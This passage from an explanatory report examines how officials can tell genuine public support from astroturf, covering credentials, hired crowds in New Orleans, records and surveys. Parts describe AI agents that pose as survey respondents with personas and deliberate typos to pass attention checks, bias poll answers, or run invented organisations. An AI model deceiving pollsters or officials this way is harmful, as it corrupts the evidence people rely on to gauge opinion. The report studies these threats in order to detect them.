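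Exclusion is a problem in democracies too. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees often struggle to get one. Adler and colleagues argue that websites can accept several kinds of issuer, including ones that require no papers. They add that going without credentials also has risks, because people who can't tell humans from AI may come to distrust all strangers. But each way of getting a credential has a weakness. Iris scans work for nearly everybody but alarm many civil liberties groups. If friends can vouch for someone, a person with several separate circles of friends might get a credential through each.

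Excluding people without credentials would also distort what officials learn about public opinion. Suppose 10,000 residents write in favour of a development and 10,000 write against it, all of them genuine. If 60% of the supporters have credentials but only 30% of the opponents do, perhaps because many opponents are recent immigrants, an office that counts only verified letters would see 6,000 in favour and 3,000 against. Officials would then mistake an even split for a two-to-one majority.

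People may also sell or rent their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them to bots, if services don't limit how often a credential can be used. They argue that a limit would make credentials scarce and give owners more to lose by selling them. That argument is weaker for public comments than for bank accounts, because someone who never intended to write to an air board loses nothing by letting a stranger use her one account there.

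Even so, renting credentials restores a cost per account that language models had almost eliminated. If a credential rented for $5, then 20,000 of them would cost $100,000, the same as the earlier estimate for human letter-writers. The $5 is a guess, and the real price would depend on how often the holder had to verify again. A strict system might work like World's new check for Zoom calls, which compares the Orb's image with a live selfie and with the video feed, as Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*. A pass lasts 24 hours by default, though employers can extend it to 30 days.

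World's recruitment shows that money can persuade people to enrol. It offered a cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who had their eyes scanned, and Kenya's High Court found in May 2025 that this had induced their consent. The court ordered the project to delete the data it had collected there. The Philippine privacy regulator reached a similar view that October. Hong Kong's privacy regulator had stopped the scanning there in 2024, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Tools for Humanity says that it stores no personal or biometric data and that the verification information stays on the user's phone (Fortune, 2025).

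An issuer might also cheat. A government that runs covert campaigns could give its own staff thousands of extra credentials, and websites couldn't spot them, because every valid proof looks alike by design. Adler and colleagues propose outside audits, published source code and a choice of issuers. Auditors could compare the number of keys on the list with the number of people who enrolled, but they would need enrolment records that a dishonest government controls. Under any design, adding issuers reduces each one's power but raises the number of accounts a single person can open.

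### Real people with someone else's message

A credential requirement would have stopped most of the fake comments on net neutrality in 2017. The student who submitted 7.7 million of them would have needed a credential for each one. The broadband industry's contractors had millions of people's names, but they would also have needed those people's phones.

Proof that each participant is a real person wouldn't have stopped the insurers' postcards in 1985, because real policyholders sent them. A credential answers only one of the four questions that "authentic" combines, which is whether a real person is behind each voice. It can't show whether that person holds the view or consented to the message, who wrote it, or who organised and paid for the campaign. The Bell Canada employees who reviewed their own company's apps would have passed the check, and so would Latin American researchers who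 apparently didn't know they worked for Russians.

A credential proving that the sender is a real person doesn't show that she is a constituent. She could combine it with a second one proving that she lives in the district, as Adler and colleagues suggest for facts such as residence. In a small town, however, proving that she lives on a particular street may identify her almost as well as her name would.

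Cyborg propaganda passes every identity check because its participants are real people. Kunst and colleagues point to RentAHuman.ai, a site where people take on tasks that AI systems assign and pay for. They say the human there supplies the identity while the AI supplies the intent. Some researchers have proposed also checking that verified people wrote their own messages, by analysing their typing rhythm or blocking pasted text. A participant could get around a ban on pasting by retyping the draft.

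In the formula for the effective number of voices, credentials make n, the number of letters, reliable, but they don't measure r, the correlation between the letters. An official can be sure that 20,000 different people sent the letters, but not that they arrived at their arguments independently.

Identity checks would probably also push sponsors towards real supporters. The earlier estimate for recruiting 20,000 letter-writers with a voice model was at least $40,000, or about $2 each. If renting a credential cost $5, it would be cheaper to find sympathisers and write their letters for them, and doing so would carry much less legal risk than forgery.

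## Do turnout, money trails, persistence and surveys still show real support?

Turnout, financial records, a group's history and random-sample surveys provide evidence that doesn't depend on online text, although sponsors have found ways around most of them. Getting a sympathiser to attend a public hearing costs a sponsor far more than getting her to sign a letter, and language models have done little to change that.

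### Protest turnout

In *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, LaGina Gause (2020) tested whether legislators respond more to people who find it harder to protest. She compared votes in the US Congress between 1991 and 1996 with protests on civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties reported in the *New York Times*. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than those of non-protesters, and they favoured minority, low-income and grassroots protesters over better-resourced ones. UC San Diego's *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest* reports that legislators were 46% more likely to back demands from Black protesters than from white ones, and 32% more likely to back low-income protesters than higher-income ones.

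Her book, *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, explains this with a signalling model. Groups with few resources can protest only when an issue matters a great deal to them, while well-resourced groups can protest about almost anything. A legislator who ignores the poorer group therefore risks losing votes. This signal becomes less reliable when a sponsor secretly pays people to attend, because the payment removes the hardship that made their protest believable. A payment of $60 probably tempts people with little money most, so the crowds that legislators find most persuasive may also be the cheapest to hire.

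The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that large protests had become weaker evidence of a movement's strength well before generative AI. In WNYC Studios' *The Power of a Protest*, she said that a march worries politicians because of what else its organisers might be able to do, so "the easier a protest is to do, the less power it signals". Planning for the 1963 March on Washington began nine months ahead. In an essay excerpted in New Savanna's *Protest marches aren't what they used to be* (2017), she wrote that before e-mail and mobile phones, being able to bring a quarter of a million people together was a fair proxy for the civil rights movement's strength. Turkey's 2013 Gezi Park protests formed almost overnight and, according to a Jotwell review of her work, hadn't led to a sustained political movement.

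Tufekci relies on comparisons between famous movements that differed in much besides their tools. In Chief Organizer's *Digital “Tools” for Organizing Protests and Building the Movements that Follow* (2017), a community organiser replies that size obviously matters and that Tufekci is judging a protest as if it were a movement. The Tea Party rallies that Madestam et al. studied took place in 2009, when organisers already had Facebook, yet members of Congress voted more conservatively after the large ones. So a big march today is probably weaker evidence of an organisation's strength than it was in 1963, but it can still show that many people cared enough to come.

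### The hired supporters in New Orleans

Some crowds don't show real support. In 2017 Entergy New Orleans, the city's electricity company, wanted the city council to approve a $210 million gas power plant. It hired a public relations firm, the Hawthorn Group, to bring supporters to public hearings. Hawthorn then hired Crowds on Demand, a company that supplies people for protests and meetings. Dozens of people in matching orange T-shirts received $60 to attend or $200 to deliver a prewritten speech, and some were professional actors.

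The Lens' *Documents show Entergy, PR firm knew more about astroturfing campaign* (2018) reconstructed the operation from thousands of pages that Entergy later gave the council. Hawthorn charged $28,680 for 75 supporters and 10 speakers at the October 2017 hearing, about $337 a person. For a hearing the following February, it charged $22,478 for 30 supporters and 10 speakers, about $562 a person. If the participants at the first hearing all received the standard rates, their pay came to $6,500, less than a quarter of the bill, and the rest went to recruiting, coaching and secrecy.

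The hired crowd also kept opponents out. Before the February hearing, Entergy's staff discussed getting their people there ahead of a bus of opponents, and Crowds on Demand arranged for its speakers to arrive two hours early. The room filled, security guards closed the doors, and opponents protested in the hallway. The committee approved the application 4 to 1, and the full council approved it 6 to 1 in March 2018. Nobody can tell how many of those votes the hired crowd influenced.

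Unlike generating letters, hiring people creates witnesses. At the October hearing, Danil Faust, a former candidate for the state legislature, saw a friend in an orange shirt, who put a finger to his lips. The friend later told Faust that he had been paid. If each of 85 hired people had only a 2% chance of talking, there was an 82% chance that at least one would. But Faust's tweets had no effect on the vote five months later. Adam Swart, the head of Crowds on Demand, dismissed him as lacking much credibility or a large audience, and The Lens published its account of the payments only after the council had approved the plant.

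In 2025 Swart told Fox News that protesters usually earn between about $100 and a few hundred dollars, and that requests for paid protesters had risen 400% in a year. He also claimed to have turned down a job worth about $20 million for a national rally against President Trump (*Advocacy group CEO claims he was offered $20M to recruit protesters*). These claims advertise his business, and he offered no records to support them. At the October price, 10,000 people would cost about $3.4 million, so hiring is far more practical for a council hearing than for a mass march.

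Swart argues that no protest is truly organic and that the people he pays genuinely share the cause. Many of them may, but the New Orleans campaign still has two of the features that Walker associates with astroturf, a heavy incentive to take part and a hidden sponsor. Hawthorn told Swart that "the client CANNOT be disclosed in this effort."

An AI agent could do much of a crowd recruiter's work, including posting advertisements, screening replies, sending scripts and arranging payment. It could already hire people through RentAHuman.ai, a site where AI systems hire people for tasks, but there doesn't seem to be a documented case of an agent assembling a political crowd. Using an agent would save money on recruiters, but the organizer would still have to pay dozens of people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

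### Counting crowds and checking footage

Outsiders can estimate the size of a crowd without trusting its organisers. The usual method, which the journalism professor Herbert Jacobs developed in Berkeley in the 1960s, multiplies the area people occupy by how densely they stand. A full plaza of 10,000 square metres holds about 10,000 people if each has a square metre, and about 25,000 if they stand two or three to a square metre. For a march, observers can count people passing a fixed point. If 200 pass each minute for 90 minutes, about 18,000 have marched. Two teams using different methods can check each other's estimates, but a crowd count doesn't show who paid for people's transport.

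AI video can show a crowd that never gathered. Such a video is unlikely to fool a council if it shows the council's own chamber, since the members were there. It is more likely to fool people far away, or people who see it before anyone has checked it. A real crowd of thousands leaves independent traces that a fake clip doesn't, such as other people's videos, police reports and train passengers. An operator can generate several clips from different angles, but can't easily supply local witnesses whom a reporter already knows.

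People also falsely claim that real crowds are fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd at her rally in Detroit. Thousands of people had attended, and journalists' footage from several angles showed that the crowd was real. The organizers of a small protest with no journalists present would find it harder to disprove such a claim.

### Corporate and financial records

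Records can reveal a sponsor even when everyone in the crowd is real. Researchers can check a group's incorporation date, officers, tax returns and the firms it pays without relying on its own publicity. A convincing AI-written history can't change the date in a state registry. However, a sponsor can take over an older organisation, just as it can take over an older social media account.

Shared contractors can be especially useful clues. In 2009, when Hawthorn was working for a coal industry association, its subcontractor sent members of Congress forged letters from minority and senior citizens' groups opposing a climate bill. Energy and Policy Institute's *Hawthorn Group, PR firm behind paid actors scandal in New Orleans* documents the firm's earlier work for utilities. A councillor who had known of Hawthorn's involvement would have had good reason to ask how the firm found its supporters.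 But its name became public only after the vote, too late for the council to use this history.

Even with subpoena powers, the council couldn't establish everything. Its investigators concluded that Entergy "knew or should have known" about the payments (New Orleans City Council, *Council Announces $5M Fine and Penalty Procedure for Entergy*, 2018). Some executives refused to hand over material, claiming legal privilege, according to the local television station WGNO. The documents contained no direct correspondence between Entergy and Crowds on Demand, because Hawthorn was the intermediary. Entergy maintained that Hawthorn had broken its contract and paid people without Entergy's knowledge. By February 2019, the proposed settlement was a $5 million payment and permission for the plant to go ahead (Associated Press, 2019).

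Most sponsors face no such investigation, and gaps in American disclosure law can keep them hidden. Nonprofits generally have to publish an annual return showing their revenue and officers, but most can keep donors' names private. They must list their highest-paid outside contractors only above $100,000, so a nonprofit that paid Hawthorn $55,000, the amount Entergy paid, wouldn't have had to name the firm. Federal lobbying reports omit what groups spend on recruiting the public. Returns can also arrive long after a group's first campaigns end. A group formed in June 2026, as Neighbors for Strong Communities was, wouldn't have to file its first return until May 2027 if it used the calendar year, and could extend that to November.

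Finding a hidden payment is much stronger evidence that a campaign is manufactured than finding nothing is that it is real. Suppose a reporter finds a concealed sponsor behind 40% of manufactured campaigns and mistakenly identifies one behind 1% of real ones. If the two kinds of campaign are equally common, a campaign with an apparent hidden sponsor has only about a 2% chance of being real. If the reporter finds no sponsor, the chance rises from 50% to about 62%.

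Supporters with financial ties to a company can also be sincere. The Lens reported in November 2018 that while the council was considering Entergy's fine, it received letters from charities that the company funded. A lawyer for the plant's opponents argued that urging grant recipients to support the company publicly broke tax law. The charities may well have sincerely wanted to defend a donor they valued, but council members needed to know about the grants to decide how much weight to give the letters.

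### Years of activity and open disagreement

Those charities existed before the dispute, so they would have passed any test based on age. But a group that has met for years, collected dues and elected leaders is harder to fake than one that appears a month before a vote. Hawthorn's president, Suzanne Hammelman, understood this and advised Entergy against bringing a crowd without an organisation behind it, warning that "questions will be asked" about who the people were and who had brought them.

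Her firm had offered to build such an organisation. Its first proposal, which would have cost up to $663,000, included a group that would go on advocating for Entergy's later projects. A revised version added prominent local supporters and a Facebook group meant to gain 3,000 to 5,000 members in a month. Entergy instead paid about $55,000 for the two crowds. The price difference roughly indicates what the appearance of a lasting movement cost in 2017, although the larger campaign would also have done more.

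AI has made much of that appearance cheaper to produce. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, 200 invented members could each post every day for three years for about $19 in total, assuming the same post length as earlier. The next table lists what agents could probably supply and what a sponsor would still need. It is a judgement based on what models can do in other settings, since nobody seems to have measured how often such a fake organisation would deceive a reporter or an official.

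| Sign of a real group | What agents could probably supply | What the sponsor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Years of activity | Posts, newsletters and meeting minutes | An early start, or an older group to take over |
| Dues | Member lists and payment reminders | Separate people or bank accounts to pay from |
| Named local leaders | Replies by e-mail and phone | Someone to meet whom neighbours recognise |
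| Open disagreement | Written arguments between members | Members on both sides who can appear in person |
| Work after the vote | Further posts and letters | People at the next meeting |

A group's total dues are weak evidence of support, because a single sponsor can supply all the money. The number of separate people who pay is better evidence, though a group has good reasons not to publish its members' names. A reporter could ask to speak to ten members chosen from the membership list, instead of two suggested by the group.

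Open disagreement is informative because sponsors usually want to control the message. Entergy's communications manager discouraged the hired supporters from mentioning the city's faulty distribution network, since opponents of the plant were citing the power cuts. WGNO reported that the paid speakers tended to use the same phrases, such as "brain-eating amoeba" and "cascading outages". Real supporters might have wanted both a new plant and better power lines. But a sponsor who knows that officials look for disagreement can tell AI agents to write some. Genuine groups also have a reason to hide their disagreements, since the Belgian politicians in Wouters and Walgrave's experiment responded better to a united protest.

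Persistence after a defeat is harder to stage, because a sponsor has less reason to keep paying. Opponents of the New Orleans plant sued the council after the vote and wanted it to restart the process. One of the main groups against the plant, the Alliance for Affordable Energy, had earlier visited neighbourhood associations to discuss power cuts, and twelve associations asked on a single day to join an official investigation into the cuts. A coordination detector might have flagged those requests, but anyone could have attended the associations' meetings. Evidence from after a vote comes too late to inform it, and an official who demands a long record will also turn away residents who organised last month because that was when they learned of the project.

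### What a random sample adds

A survey can reach people who never write, march or join anything. In a probability sample, researchers choose whom to contact at random, so the error from chance is predictable. For an evenly divided question and 1,000 respondents, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031

or about 3 percentage points either way. Sending officials 20,000 letters, or 2 million, doesn't change that figure, unless the campaign also changes people's minds.

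The margin covers only chance error. Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the comparison, puts response rates for the most rigorous probability samples at between 1.6% and 3.4%, and argues that people who answer surely differ from those who don't. Pollsters weight their results to correct for known differences such as age and education, but other differences may remain. At those rates, getting 1,000 answers would require between 29,000 and 63,000 invitations, which is more than the number of homes in many towns. A council that writes to its own residents may get a higher response rate, and 400 answers would still give a margin of about 5 points.

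Surveys also miss how much people care. Someone who mildly dislikes a project counts as much as someone who would change her vote over it. Pollsters can ask whether respondents feel "strongly", but saying so takes no effort. Gause's findings suggest that legislators take notice of protests partly because they show how much people care.

### AI agents as survey respondents

Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, which people join themselves, often for small payments, so fake respondents can join too. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program running on OpenAI's o4-mini model that completes surveys by itself. It adopted a persona, kept track of its earlier answers and typed with plausible mistakes. In 6,000 trials of questions designed to catch inattentive respondents, it made 10 errors. It also declined 97.7% of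 tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

The program could also bias a poll. When Westwood told it never to answer negatively about China, the share of its answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%. He also found that adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents to seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, would have changed which candidate appeared to be ahead. The race was very close, so this is little evidence about polls with a wide gap, such as those on data centres.

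In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood tested only whether the program could complete a survey. They point out that an operator would also have to create accounts, build up a credible history and avoid the panel's checks for coordinated activity. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it. Their objection matters a good deal for anyone trying to rig a particular poll. If a pollster draws 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000, an operator would need about 3,250 accounts to expect 52 of them in the sample.

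In later tests, the problem depended heavily on the survey panel. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey given in person to 211 people to find tests that humans seldom fail. The five best tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of them. Across seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific, not clearly different from the in-person result, to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in answers. An earlier study funded by Prolific, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, found likely AI text in under 1% of responses from 12 companies and about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk.

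Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all their tests to build an agent that would pass them. The agent passed every time, but it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants received $1. The researchers conclude that such agents are too expensive for people who take surveys for the money. A political sponsor, however, doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, 52 completed surveys would cost about $324, far less than a single hired crowd in New Orleans, though the sponsor would still need the accounts.

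The running costs are also falling. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, including three that run on a powerful home computer for only the price of electricity. Each agent failed at least one check, but the free ones did about as well as the commercial ones. Their written answers differed most from those of real people. However, nobody had fine-tuned them on human responses. In Dawkins and colleagues' test of social media posts, fine-tuning removed most of the differences that detectors relied on.

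Ordinary cheating is still a serious problem. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that 18% of respondents to a November 2024 opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults claimed at least one thing that was almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station. Matching respondents to voter records, much like the identity checks officials might use for letters, didn't help. Half of the respondents refused to give their details, and they were less likely to be bogus than those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else.

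A large sample doesn't correct for fraudulent answers. In 2025 Britain's Bible Society published *The Quiet Revival*, which used YouGov surveys and appeared to show monthly church attendance among people aged 18 to 24 rising from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024. According to The Daily Declaration, the later survey had more than 13,000 respondents, which would give a random sample a margin of error below 1 point. In March 2026 YouGov disclosed that it had failed to apply some of its quality controls, and the society withdrew the report. *No revival in sight*, by the British research institute NatCen, explains that some respondents had apparently given fraudulent answers and that church attendance remained below its pre-pandemic level. Nothing published about the case shows that AI was involved.

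### Addresses and citizens' assemblies

In address-based sampling, researchers draw home addresses at random and invite people by post, so fake respondents can't volunteer as they do for opt-in surveys. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* compares the rewards for cheating. Someone with five AI accounts that each completed 200 opt-in surveys a day, at $1 a survey, could hypothetically make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, for an average of $11 each, so AI could earn that person about $22 a month. A sponsor who didn't care about money would still have to find the few people Pew had chosen. Westwood thinks this kind of sampling is likely to be immune to his attack.

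Someone invited to take a survey could still ask a chatbot for the answers. Citizens' assemblies prevent this more effectively by bringing randomly selected people together in person, usually over several weekends, to hear evidence and debate before they vote. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, which had 99 citizens and a chair, recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters approved the necessary constitutional change in a May 2018 referendum. With 99 members, the margin of error would be about 10 points even if everyone invited had accepted, and most people decline such invitations. Members' views after weeks of discussion may also differ from what the public thinks now.

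The selection process still has to be honest. In 2018 the Irish assembly dropped seven recently recruited members after learning that a recruiter for its polling company had found them through personal contacts rather than by the agreed method of calling at people's homes.
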